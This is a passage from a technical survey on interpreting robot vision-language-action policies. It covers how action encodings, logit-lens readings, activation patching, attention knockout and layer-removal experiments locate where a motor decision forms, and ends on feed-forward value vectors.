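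*ActionPiece* (2026) reviews encodings that replace the cosine transform with a trained network. Each token is then an index into a learned codebook, and only the network's decoder can turn it into a movement. *ActionPiece* trains its own codes to preserve the physical order of movements and measures how much of that order remains after decoding. An encoding with this property might again allow a measure similar to the distance in bins.

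### VLA-0: actions as ordinary digits

*VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) does not change the model's vocabulary. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, to write the robot's movements as integers separated by spaces. The prompt specifies the number of time steps, the number of dimensions and the largest allowed value, for example 1,000.

When a vocabulary spells numbers out in digits, each token may be only part of a number. In an example from *TokenPB* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), every digit has its own token, so the value 587 takes three. Changing the 5 to a 6 shifts the command by a tenth of its range, and changing the 7 to an 8 shifts it by a thousandth. The first digit is ambiguous until the number ends, because a 5 could begin 5, 58 or 587. Neighboring values may also share no digits, as with 499 and 500. Suppose the recorded output is 499,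 but 5 ranks highest for the first digit at a middle layer. A researcher who keeps the two recorded nines gets 599, a jump of a tenth of the range, although the policy might have continued to 500 if it had output 5 first.

The action-token mass is undefined for this policy because it reserves no tokens for actions. A researcher could add up the probability of the ten digits, but the policy also uses those digits to count cups or write dates. The prompt also asks for only integers, so the original Qwen model, with no robot training, would probably favor digits too. That model would be a useful control, since any digit probability it shares with the policy is not evidence of a motor command. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 has a milder form of this problem.

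*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the base model's contribution more directly. Before any robot training, the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT gave much higher probability to movements written in ordinary language than to the same kind of movement written in its least likely tokens. Using likely tokens helps training because the model has less to unlearn, but it makes a high digit probability in a middle layer less informative. The paper's policy also writes a plan in words, such as "move left", before any numbers, so the direction may already be in the text when a researcher reads the first digit.

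Hancock and colleagues also trained a second version of the policy that differs only in representing actions with the ten least likely tokens instead of the ten digits. The action-token mass is well defined again in this version. Comparing the two versions layer by layer could separate the movement from the model's general tendency to write numbers.

Even VLA-0's last layer does not settle what the robot does. In simulation, Goyal and colleagues average the current prediction for a time step with the predictions that earlier passes made for the same step. The executed movement may then be a number that no single pass produced. (On the physical robot they skipped the averaging, which would have required eight copies of the model running at once.)

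### Discrete Diffusion VLA: a round as well as a layer

*Discrete Diffusion VLA* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps OpenVLA's bins for the arm, but the policy fills them in by confidence instead of from left to right. Every position in the chunk starts as a mask, a placeholder for a missing token. In each round the network predicts all positions at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and leaves the rest masked. It can also mask a kept bin again if that bin's confidence falls below a threshold that rises over the rounds.

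One decoded bin is still one displacement, but the last layer's reading in an early round is provisional, so each reading must be identified by round as well as layer. A chunk of eight time steps, with ten rounds and 32 layers, gives 17,920 readings, compared with 224 for one control step of OpenVLA. Pooling the rounds would be a mistake because layer 10 might already decode to the finished bin in a late round, when the neighboring bins fixed in earlier rounds are part of the policy's input. That match would be poor evidence that layer 10 computed the movement from the image.

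The position to read also changes, because OpenVLA predicts each token at the position before it, while Discrete Diffusion VLA predicts each token at its own position. Action positions in Discrete Diffusion VLA also attend to each other in both directions, so the bin for the first time step can depend on the bin for the eighth.

The policy's output head for these positions has only 256 classes, all of them action tokens. The action-token mass is therefore 1 at every layer, so it can't be used to identify layers without motor content.

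### What the top bin hides

OpenVLA and most similar policies execute the most probable token at each position and discard the rest of the distribution, as Choi, Ahn and colleagues point out in *SCALE* (2026). This creates a threshold. Write $\tilde h$ for the normalized final vector, $w_b$ for the unembedding row of the top bin and $w_c$ for that of another bin. If something changes $\tilde h$ by $\delta$, bin $c$ overtakes bin $b$ only when

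$$(w_c-w_b)\cdot\delta>(w_b-w_c)\cdot\tilde h$$

The right-hand side is the margin, the difference between the two logits before the change. In the earlier example with five bins, the last layer gave a probability of 0.55 to the bin at 0.8 and 0.40 to the bin at 0.4, so the margin was 0.32. The table shows what happens when an intervention lowers the logit of the bin at 0.8.

| Change in the logit | Executed movement | Expected action |
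|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.600 |
| −0.30 | 0.8 | 0.567 |
| −0.34 | 0.4 | 0.562 |

A change of 0.30 has no effect on the robot, while a change of 0.34 halves the movement, even though the expected action is nearly the same in both cases.

With 256 bins, a flip to the neighboring bin is usually harmless because it changes the movement by only about 0.2 mm in the example range. But the second-ranked bin isn't always a neighbor. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the policy might give a probability of 0.51 to a movement of −0.8 and 0.49 to a movement of 0.8. The two logits then differ by only 0.04, so lowering the first by 0.05 sends the hand around the other side, while the expected action only moves from −0.016 to 0.004. In a policy that generates its tokens in order, the later dimensions depend on the new choice, so the whole command can change. In FAST, a single flipped token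 can alter the entire chunk.

The executed bin changes only when another bin's logit overtakes the highest one, so an experiment that changes a middle layer and records only the executed bins can miss an effect that nearly reached this threshold, or make a tiny effect that crossed it look dramatic. Recording the change in the logits avoids both errors. The threshold may contribute to a result in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), where interventions through sparse autoencoders had a success rate of 0 percent with 256-bin tokens and 99.2 percent with continuous outputs, though the policies also differed in other ways.

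Choi and colleagues make the threshold less sharp by sampling more randomly when the policy is uncertain. An internal change then shifts the probability of each movement, so a researcher needs repeated runs to see the effect in the robot's behavior.

### The most readable encoding is not the most successful

Zhao and colleagues compared four encodings on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of robot tasks, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the base model. An action expert generated 16 candidate chunks of movement, and the encodings were used only to score them. The language model computed the average log-probability of each candidate's tokens, and the robot executed the candidate with the highest average.

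| Encoding used for scoring | Average success |
|---|---|
| Bins (512 per dimension) | 93.0% |
| FAST | 94.4% |
| VLA-0 digits | 94.9% |
| Textual FAST | 96.8% |

Textual FAST writes FAST token numbers as ordinary digits, so a decoded token is a digit in the code for a group of coefficients. It is the hardest of the four to interpret and had the highest success rate. Bins, which are the easiest to interpret, did slightly worse than executing a single candidate without any scoring, at 93.9 percent. That gap would be 18 trials out of LIBERO's usual 2,000, too few to mean much. The 3.8-point gap between bins and Textual FAST is harder to attribute to chance.

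This comparison shows which encoding helps a language model rank movements, but Pertsch and colleagues have more direct evidence about producing them. Policies that output bins made no progress at clearing a table at 20 steps per second or folding shirts at 50, while policies that output FAST tokens learned both tasks. Switching OpenVLA from bins to FAST also considerably improved its shirt folding.

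Policies that use bins can still perform well. Discrete Diffusion VLA uses them for the arm and reaches 96.4 percent on LIBERO, compared with the 76.5 percent that Goyal and colleagues list for OpenVLA. The two policies have other differences besides prediction order, including their camera views and the use of chunks, but the result suggests that generating long sequences of similar tokens from left to right hurts performance more than the bins do.

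### Which conveniences each architecture loses

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, generalizes these difficulties. Interpretability tools for language models rely on properties that text transformers happen to have, including a single residual stream, a single unembedding matrix, layers of the same kind, one forward pass per output, and a target token that a researcher can verify. The guide gives seven cautions about such properties and sorts robot policies into seven types of architecture. Depending on its type, a policy lacks between two and six of the properties. The tools still return plausible numbers when a property is missing, but those numbers no longer mean what they would in a language model.

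The lower limit of two implies that no type of policy is entirely safe. OpenVLA keeps the unembedding matrix and the uniform stack of layers, but its target is less clear than a language model's. "Rome" is the correct completion of a sentence about where the Colosseum is, whereas many action bins may lead to a successful grasp. The demonstrator's bin is only one of them, so a layer that decodes to another bin isn't necessarily wrong.

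Discrete Diffusion VLA also does not produce each output in a single pass. SmolVLA, a small policy with an action expert, differs more from the text transformer. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, its language model uses vectors of 960 numbers and its action expert uses vectors of 480, so the language model's unembedding cannot multiply a vector from the expert. The expert's layers alternate between attention to the language model and attention among the action positions, and the policy runs the expert ten times for each chunk.

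### Policies without an action vocabulary

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) turns OpenVLA into OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with continuous output. OpenVLA-OFT replaces the unembedding with a small network, the action head, which maps the last layer's vectors directly to numbers. The policy fills empty action positions in a single pass, with attention in both directions. On LIBERO, it produces actions for eight time steps at once and succeeds in 97.1 percent of trials. The 56 "action tokens" sometimes mentioned in descriptions of OpenVLA-OFT are positions in the sequence that don't correspond to vocabulary entries.

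To read a middle layer of OpenVLA-OFT, a researcher has to apply this action head to it, which gives one number per dimension and time step, with no probabilities, entropy or runner-up. Training minimizes absolute error, so the best single prediction is the median of the demonstrated movements. If 51 percent of demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left, the median is a movement to the left, and the output doesn't reflect the other 49 percent. The head also doesn't round its output to bins, so even small internal changes can alter the robot's movement.

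The head is less dependable than the unembedding. It is nonlinear, so its output, unlike a logit, does not split into exact contributions from individual layers. It was also trained only on last-layer vectors, so it may respond arbitrarily to vectors from earlier layers.

For policies with an action expert, the readout also depends on the denoising step. Such an expert starts from random noise and moves it toward an action over several steps. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, called flow matching, $x_0$ is the noise, $a$ the action, and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1:

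$$x_\tau=(1-\tau)x_0+\tau a$$

The network learns to output the velocity $v=a-x_0$. When a researcher applies the output head to a middle layer of such a network, the result is a velocity, and the implied action follows from it:

$$\hat a=x_\tau+(1-\tau)v$$

This formula can make the estimate from a layer with no motor content look accurate. Suppose the action is 0.8 and the noise was −1. At $\tau=0.9$ the partly denoised value is already 0.62. A layer whose readout is a velocity of 0 then gives an estimate of 0.62, although all of the information in it came from earlier steps. At $\tau=0$ the same readout would give −1. Estimates from different steps are therefore comparable only if the researcher first subtracts what $x_\tau$ already contains.

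The readouts that Jiang and colleagues built for four continuous policies differ in their details.

| Policy | Denoising steps | Layers per step | What replaces the unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10 | 18 | Normalization that depends on the step, then the action projection |
| GR00T N1.7 | 4 | 32 | Normalization and adjustment for the step, then a projection and a mapping for the specific robot |
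| FastWAM | 10 | 30 | The trained action head |
| LingBot-VA | 10 | 30 | Normalization that depends on the step, then the action projection |

π0.5 has 180 combinations of step and layer, and each yields a block of ten time steps by seven dimensions. A researcher who used the normalization from the wrong step would still get a complete block of plausible movements.

In *PAIR*, the fit of a linear probe on a baseline policy with continuous actions improved from block to block and reached an $R^2$ of 0.844 (1 would be a perfect prediction) only at the last block. A linear probe does not use the policy's head, so a mismatch with the head cannot explain the weaker fit in the earlier blocks.

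## When a motor decision forms

The point when OpenVLA settles on a movement can be a layer in one forward pass, a position among the seven action tokens, or a control step in the episode. The logit lens identifies the layer, but what that layer means depends on the token position and the control step.

### Layer, token position and control step

The seven passes run one after another, so layer 5 of the pass for the second translation runs after layer 32 of the pass for the first. If the first token already sends the hand toward the left of two cups, and the lens shows the second translation settled at layer 6, that early settling may only be a consequence of the first token. Later passes can also reuse intermediate results by attending to the vectors that earlier positions produced at each layer. Averaging the settling layer over all seven positions would hide these differences. The gripper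 would probably lower the average, because its command changes only a few times per episode and is easy to predict.

OpenVLA sees only the current image, so an earlier choice of cup can influence the next command only through the scene, for example because the hand is now closer to that cup. *VLA-Trace* reports a result consistent with this. When the robot in the camera image was painted over with background color, OpenVLA's average success on the four LIBERO suites fell from 69.5 percent to almost zero. Painting over the target objects reduced it less, by 47.8 percentage points. But an image without a robot is also unlike anything in the training data, so the drop to almost zero doesn't prove that the policy uses the hand's position to stay with a choice.

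*VLA-Trace* also tracked attention through each episode. Many tasks in the LIBERO-10 suite have two parts, such as turning on a stove and then putting a moka pot on it. In both OpenVLA and π0.5, attention from the action positions to the image followed this order, moving for instance from the stove to the pot. Averaging the commitment layer over all control steps in an episode could hide a difference between the two parts.

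### Four criteria for commitment

The commitment layer is the first layer from which a stated property of the decoded action no longer changes. Three properties come from the lens alone. With $\hat b_\ell$ for the top bin at layer $\ell$, $c_b$ for the center of bin $b$ and $a_0$ for the normalized value that means no movement, they give

$$\ell_{\text{exact}}=\min\{\ell:\ \hat b_j=\hat b_L\ \text{for all}\ j\ge\ell\}$$

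$$\ell_{k}=\min\{\ell:\ |\hat b_j-\hat b_L|\le k\ \text{for all}\ j\ge\ell\}$$

$$\ell_{\text{sign}}=\min\{\ell:\ \operatorname{sign}(c_{\hat b_j}-a_0)=\operatorname{sign}(c_{\hat b_L}-a_0)\ \text{for all}\ j\ge\ell\}$$

The fourth criterion is how much of the difference in movement carries over when a researcher patches the layer's vector from a donor run into a recipient run:

$$E_\ell=\frac{x_{\text{patched}}-x_{\text{recipient}}}{x_{\text{donor}}-x_{\text{recipient}}}$$

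Here $x$ is the displacement that the policy outputs. $E_\ell$ is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the recipient's displacement matches the donor's. The commitment layer is the first layer from which $E_\ell$ stays above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

The next table applies all four to invented readings of a first translation at every fourth layer. It uses the displacement range from the earlier example, where bins 102 and above move the hand forward and each bin is about 0.2 mm wide. The run in the table is also the donor.

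| Layer | Top bin | Direction | Distance from final bin | Share transferred by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | Backward | 68 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 120 | Forward | 38 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 97 | Backward | 61 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 125 | Forward | 33 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 150 | Forward | 8 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 155 | Forward | 3 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 157 | Forward | 1 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 158 | Forward | 0 | 1.00 |

The action decoded by the lens has the final sign from layer 16 on, stays within ten bins of the final bin from layer 20, and matches it exactly from layer 32. Patching places the decision at layer 12, where the lens still decodes a backward movement. This can happen if the vector at layer 12 represents the cup's location in a form that only later layers convert into a bin. Conversely, a layer may decode to the final bin even though patching it has little effect, because later layers overwrite the copied vector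 with information from the image patches.

All four definitions require the property to hold at every later layer. Otherwise the sign would count as settled at layer 8, four layers before it flips. The exact criterion is never met at an earlier layer than the criterion with a tolerance of $k$ bins, but the sign can settle before or after the tolerance criterion is met. If the final bin were 103, a layer that decoded to 97 would be within ten bins of it and still have the wrong sign. The tolerance should depend on the task, because five bins are about 1 mm in this example and could be much more on an axis with a wider range.

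A commitment layer should also be compared with chance. If the hand moves forward in 80 percent of a dataset's control steps, a layer whose bias always favors a forward bin will match the final sign in 80 percent of them, whatever the image shows. Comparing each layer's bin with the final bin of another randomly chosen control step gives the agreement rate expected without information about the image. Layers that put little probability on action tokens should be excluded.

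The patching result depends on which positions the researcher copies. Copying the vectors of the entire prompt would transfer the first translation at any layer, because all later computation would match the donor run. When a policy always outputs its most probable token, the image and the instruction determine the action before layer 1 runs. So a policy has no single layer at which an action becomes determined, and a commitment layer describes one position and one way of reading it.

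### What blocking attention shows about OpenVLA

The most direct evidence would be these four numbers, measured over many control steps of OpenVLA or another policy with binned tokens. *VLA-Trace* and the 2026 studies of layer removal and patching instead altered the network's computation and recorded the robot's success or movement, so they provide only indirect evidence about timing. *VLA-Trace* comes closest because it tested OpenVLA with its action tokens.

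*VLA-Trace* uses attention knockout, which adds a very large negative number to selected attention scores before the softmax. This reduces the corresponding attention weights to zero without changing the model's parameters. The success rates below are for knockout applied to all layers at once, averaged over four LIBERO suites with 200 episodes each.

| What the action positions cannot attend to | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
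|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Image | 23.4% | 1.0% |
| Text | 0.0% | 83.1% |

π0.5, which has an action expert, needs the image while it generates the action and can mostly do without the text. OpenVLA fails completely without the text. Without the image it still succeeds in 44 percent of episodes on the suite that tests spatial relations, but in only 1 percent on the long two-part tasks. Some visual information must therefore reach the action tokens through other positions. The prompt is the obvious route, since its words can attend to the image patches. When the researchers cut off the image while OpenVLA was processing the prompt, success fell to zero on every suite.

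For OpenVLA, *VLA-Trace* defines the action positions as the positions of the action tokens themselves, but the model predicts the first translation one position earlier, at the end of the prompt. Under that definition, the knockout would not affect the first translation, and the surviving 23.4 percent would partly reflect a command predicted with full access to the image.

The zero result from blocking the text is also hard to interpret. Blocking only the newline lowered the result by 0.4 points, so masking is not harmful in itself. But the experiment removed both the task words and the fixed question around them, and the network had never run without either. The failure could come from losing the instruction or from losing positions where the model had gathered visual information.

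*VLA-Trace* then applied the knockout at individual layers and in windows of three, five or seven neighboring layers. On the long tasks, π0.5 had a narrow weak point: success dropped to 4 percent when the researchers blocked the image at the most sensitive layer, but stayed close to normal whichever layer they blocked the text at. OpenVLA's success fell to zero when they blocked the text at several depths. *VLA-Trace* concludes that critical information is more widely distributed in OpenVLA. These layers don't seem able to stand in for one another, since blocking the text at any one of them was enough to make the robot fail.

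This suggests that OpenVLA's action positions take in information from the prompt at several depths. Suppose a lens curve showed the final bin settled at layer 14, but blocking the text at layer 20 made the robot fail. Either the choice of bin was still tentative at layer 14, or the command was already complete and the mask damaged it. Success rates cannot distinguish these cases, because an error in any of the seven action dimensions at any control step can make an episode fail. Decoding the bins after blocking the text could, because it would show which dimension changed and by how much.

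### Removing layers and retraining

If a policy works as well with half its layers, it may seem that the decision must form in the other half. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Drop-Then-Recovery*, removed whole layers from four policies and then fine-tuned what remained. All four produce continuous actions, so none of the results come from binned tokens. In OpenVLA-OFT, the continuous version of OpenVLA, they removed every second layer of the 32-layer language model. Average success on LIBERO after retraining was 98.3 percent, compared with 95.0 percent for the full model under the same training budget. With only the first and last layers left, it was still 95.1 percent. (The improvement may be partly an artifact of a weak baseline, since Kim and colleagues had reported 97.1 percent for the full model.)

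These numbers show that two layers of the language model are enough to learn LIBERO. They don't show that the full model used only two, because retraining can move a computation into whatever layers remain. Sun and colleagues also removed layers from a trained policy without retraining it, which is a better test of what the original network used. On the LIBERO-Goal suite the results were:

| Change to OpenVLA-OFT | Retrained | Success |
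|---|---|---|
| None | No further training | 98% |
| 16 layers removed | Yes | 100% |
| 30 layers removed | Yes | 90% |
| 4 layers removed | No | 78% |
| 8 layers removed | No | 18% |
| Attention removed from 8 layers | No | 98% |

Removing eight layers from the trained policy ruined it, although removing sixteen before training did no harm. The researchers chose the eight layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, as measured by cosine similarity. Small changes to the stream can therefore be essential to a policy that has learned to rely on them.

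In the last row, removing attention from eight layers while keeping every layer's feed-forward block had no effect on success. The policy evidently did not need to move more information between positions at those depths, but it may still have needed the processing within each position. Feed-forward blocks can affect the output at any depth in OpenVLA too, where Häon and colleagues found action tokens in the value vectors of every layer.

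Sun and colleagues also propose a better way to choose which layers to remove. They imagine a gate $\alpha_j$ that scales $F_j$, the amount layer $j$ adds to the stream, and compute how strongly the training loss $\mathcal L$ reacts to a small change in the gate:

$$I_j=\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\alpha_j}\right|_{\alpha_j=1}=\mathbb{E}\left|\left\langle\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_j},\,F_j\right\rangle\right|$$

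One measure of a layer's importance gives it a high score if it adds something in a direction to which the rest of the network is sensitive, even if the addition is small. When 16 of the 18 language layers in π0.5 were removed and the model was retrained, choosing the layers by this measure led to 92.2 percent success on LIBERO, compared with 81.9 percent when choosing them by cosine similarity. Because small additions can matter, layers across which the decoded bin barely moves may still contribute to the action.

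In *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) removed layers from three other continuous policies before fine-tuning. They measured redundancy with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to each other. With layers cut from both the language model and the action network, π0 scored 93.9 percent on LIBERO, compared with 94.6 for the full policy, and GR00T-N1.5 scored 93.0, compared with 93.9. Removing the layers collapsed the internal vectors into a narrow region, and fine-tuning spread them out again into an arrangement close to the original. Because the remaining layers reorganized during fine-tuning, their activity is poor evidence of what they did in the full policy.

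CKA also ignores rotations. In the earlier toy model with *left*, *right* and *cup*, the two layers differ only by a quarter turn, so their CKA would be 1, the highest possible value. Yet the logit lens can read the direction at only one of them. Two neighboring layers can therefore look redundant by CKA even though the command becomes readable only at the second.

The standard benchmark may also be too easy to reveal what the missing layers did. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies the conditions, removing half of π0.5's language layers lowered its score from 81.4 to 77.6 percent. Sun and colleagues found that the loss was largest, at 10.6 points, when the arm started from an unusual pose, and about half that when the instruction's wording changed. In a parcel-sorting test on a real robot, the half-depth policy stayed within about 3 points of the full one under normal conditions, while a version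 with two language layers lost about 8 points. The two-layer version did worse still under green light, at 35 percent compared with 50.

Some policies skip layers at run time. Nguyen and colleagues describe DeeR-VLA as having additional prediction heads at intermediate depths and stopping at one of them when the situation is simple. This doesn't show at which layer an ordinary policy forms its decision, because DeeR-VLA's intermediate layers and heads are trained to produce an action. In a policy like Discrete Diffusion VLA, which fills in its tokens over several rounds, stopping early can instead mean using fewer rounds. Every round still runs through all the layers, so using fewer rounds doesn't show at which layer the decision forms either.

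### Object first, location later

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses patching to separate two parts of a decision: which object to reach for, and where that object is. It studies three policies, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, all of which have action experts. The experiments use 13 pairs of household objects, with each pair photographed in two arrangements that swap the objects' positions.

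Take a recipient run with an apple on the left, a banana on the right and the instruction to pick up the apple. The researchers copied vectors into it from three kinds of donor run. In one, the objects had changed places and the instruction asked for the banana, so the target was still on the left. In another, only the instruction was different, and in the last only the arrangement. What happens to the reach depends on the information in the copied vector:

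| Information in the copied vector | Both differ, target on the same side | Only the instruction differs | Only the arrangement differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the objects | Redirected | Unchanged | Redirected |
| Requested object | Redirected | Redirected | Unchanged |
| Location of the target | Unchanged | Redirected | Redirected |

The left-hand column distinguishes a vector that encodes the object from one that encodes its location. A vector for "banana" sends the recipient's hand to the right, where its own banana lies, while a vector for "the target is on the left" has no effect because the hand was already going left.

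The researchers measured the effect with a version of $E$ for whole trajectories, which compares the patched movement with the robot's movement in the same scene when the instruction names the other object. Patches to the early image positions acted as if they transferred the arrangement of the objects, and patches to the noun in the instruction, in early layers, acted as if they transferred the identity of the requested object. In deeper layers, patches to the text positions acted as if they transferred the target's location, even when the donor and recipient had identical instructions.

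The action experts read this location from a narrow range of layers. In MolmoBot, replacing what the expert receives from layer 24 of 36 moved the trajectory more than halfway to the other object, and replacing three layers around it moved the trajectory almost 70 percent of the way. Replacing three layers produced a shift of over 70 percent in π0.5 and over 40 percent in MolmoAct2. When the donor's target was on the same side, the effect never exceeded 2.2 percent, so the experts were evidently not inferring the location from the object's identity.

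OpenVLA has no expert, so its own remaining layers must turn the object's location into bins. As in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, its image positions cannot attend to the instruction. If OpenVLA works in similar stages, it could select the object in early layers, locate it in middle layers and compute the bin after that. The logit lens at an action position would detect only the bin.

The logit lens might also be applied at the wrong token position. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching just four text tokens kept 89 percent of the effect of patching all the text. They were the noun, the full stop after the task, the "The" that followed, and a "the" in a later phrase about the robot's state. Patching the last prompt position before the action became most effective only around layers 22 and 23. A reading at OpenVLA's last prompt position could likewise show no clear choice of action while a full stop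 a few tokens earlier already encoded the cup's location.

All the patches were at the first control step of an episode, with two possible locations, so they provide little evidence about how a policy times a grasp. The researchers also tested MolmoBot on complete tasks after cutting all but one of the expert's 36 connections to the language model. After 50,000 further training updates, a policy that kept only the connection to layer 24 averaged 44.5 percent success, close to the original's 46.9 percent. A policy that kept only the connection to layer 12 reached 17.8 percent, so retraining did not make up for reading from too early a layer.

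The MolmoBot result seems to conflict with the π0.5 of Sun and colleagues, which recovered to 91.0 percent on LIBERO with a single language layer. However, their policy kept its full 18-layer action expert, and part of each removed layer still fed the expert. MolmoBot was also tested in simulated houses that were not in its training data, whereas LIBERO mostly repeats familiar scenes with short instructions. The MolmoBot result is better evidence that the depth of the computation matters, although 50,000 updates may have been too few to rebuild that computation.

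### A decision that starts before it is readable

The main objection to using the logit lens to tell when a decision forms comes from research on language models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the layers where an answer becomes readable with those where an intervention best produces it. The study covered 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf computed function vectors. A function vector is a layer's average activation over prompts with 15 correct examples minus its average over prompts without examples. Adding it to the residual stream of a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

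The interventions worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the answer appeared in the logit lens only at layers 28 to 32. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded although the correct token was rarely among the lens's top ten at any layer. The reverse occurred in 3. When Nadaf decoded the function vectors, even those with more than 90 percent accuracy gave incoherent lists of tokens. He concludes that they encode an instruction to compute something rather than the answer itself.

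If the same holds for a robot policy, an early layer could select the operation that leads to a movement, such as reaching for the object on the left, some 20 layers before any bin is readable. The lens would place the decision at the end of this process, and an intervention would place it at the beginning. Both placements would be correct, because they refer to different events. Even if steering works best at an early layer, that layer may not contain the movement, since later layers may still have to compute it.

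The gap in Nadaf's study could also come from how he measured it. He took the main lens readings from prompts without examples or steering, so in some cases the model may not have been about to give the correct answer. For most tasks, he counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but he counted a lens reading as successful only if it showed the answer as the next token. A robot policy with one token per action dimension would avoid this mismatch.

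Nadaf also checked whether the answer was present in a format that the unembedding cannot read. A simplified tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 gaps. It could only stretch and shift individual coordinates, so it could not have undone the quarter turn in the toy model, and a full tuned lens might have closed more. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases where steering had worked without a readable answer. None of the decoders recovered it in the other 5.

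Steering strongly changed the intermediate readings in the Mistral models. In Llama and Gemma, it hardly changed them on the tasks in question, although it worked just as well. OpenVLA is built on an older Llama model, so it's uncertain whether it would behave the same way. If it did, someone who watched only its middle-layer bins could miss an intervention that had already redirected the arm.

Experiments that steer OpenVLA at early and late layers address the same problem by measuring behavior. A more direct test would record the lens reading and the patching effect for the same control steps, at the last prompt position and at the words before it. If patching "the" at layer 12 redirected the hand, but the last prompt position did not decode to the new direction until layer 20, researchers could then look for the conversion from a location into an action bin in the layers between.

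## What the feed-forward value vectors contain

The value vectors of the feed-forward blocks are fixed weights, so a researcher can multiply each one by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring words and action tokens without running the policy. Applying the logit lens to the residual stream, by contrast, requires running the policy on a camera image and an instruction. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors, 11,008 in each of its 32 layers.

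### From a matrix product to a list of tokens

A feed-forward block consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $f$ between them. Leaving out constant terms, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the simplest version as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

The first product gives one number per neuron, the dot product of the input $x$ with that neuron's row $k_i$ of $K$. The function $f$ turns this number into the neuron's activation, $f_i(x)=f(x\cdot k_i)$. The second product multiplies each activation by the matching row of $V$, the value vector $w_i$, and adds up the results to give the weighted sum $\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$.

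Geva and colleagues call $k_i$ the neuron's key. It determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value vector determines what the neuron then adds to the stream. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and found the 25 passages that activated each one most. For every neuron, graduate students identified at least one pattern that several of these passages shared. One neuron in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off in the middle of a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

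The effect of a single neuron on the output follows from the softmax. Let $h$ be the stream before the neuron's contribution and $e_v$ the unembedding row of token $v$. Without the final normalization and the later layers, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, obtain

$$p\big(v\mid h+f_i(x)w_i\big)\ \propto\ \exp(e_v\cdot h)\,\exp\big(f_i(x)\;e_v\cdot w_i\big)$$

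The neuron multiplies each token's unnormalized probability by the last factor. The product $e_v\cdot w_i$ is the token's static score, which is the same for every input. Researchers sort the vocabulary by static score and name the vector after whatever the top tokens have in common. A positive activation scales all the scores equally, so their order doesn't change. Normalization can alter the order somewhat. In GPT-2, the top-30 lists with and without it overlapped by 64.5 percent on average.

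To test whether such lists mean anything, the 2022 paper sampled ten value vectors from each layer of GPT-2 and of the Wikipedia model. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least 4 of each vector's top 30 tokens, and did the same for random vectors with a matching mean and spread.

| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Real value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
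| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |

The random vectors averaged about half a pattern each, so finding a pattern in one vector is weak evidence that it encodes a concept. Patterns of meaning distinguish real vectors from random ones better than patterns of spelling or grammar do. In GPT-2, 24.9 percent of the real vectors' top tokens belonged to a pattern of meaning, compared with 4 percent for random vectors.

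### Gated activations and negative weights

The Wikipedia model's $f$ never returns a negative number. GPT-2 uses a function called GELU, which can return slightly negative ones. The activation in the robot policies is a product of two terms, which Häon and colleagues write in this form for both OpenVLA and π0:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{GELU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(k_i\cdot x)$$

Llama 2's published design uses SiLU, which has nearly the same shape, instead of GELU. The first term acts as a gate. It is close to zero when $g_i\cdot x$ is strongly negative and close to $g_i\cdot x$ when $g_i\cdot x$ is strongly positive. The second term can have either sign and any size. For example, if $g_i\cdot x$ is 2 and $k_i\cdot x$ is −1.5, the activation with GELU is about −2.9.

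A negative activation reverses the ranking. The table shows an invented value vector that a researcher would name "up" and the factor by which the neuron multiplies each token's unnormalized probability.

| Token | Static score | Activation +3 | Activation −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| cup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| down | −0.3 | 0.41 | 2.5 |

If this neuron's activation is usually negative when the robot is working, it mainly makes "up" less likely and "down" more likely. Naming a gated neuron correctly therefore requires both ends of its list and the usual sign of its activation, and finding the sign requires running the policy. Häon and colleagues name vectors by their top tokens alone, but a vector with many action tokens at the top of its list may in practice make those tokens less likely.

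### The same count before and after robot training

Häon and colleagues used these lists to study how robot training affects the original model's concepts. They compared PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and 18 layers, with π0-FAST, a robot policy trained from it. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens from the vocabulary instead of using an action expert. They chose this pair over OpenVLA and its base model because PaliGemma's larger vocabulary makes individual tokens easier to interpret.

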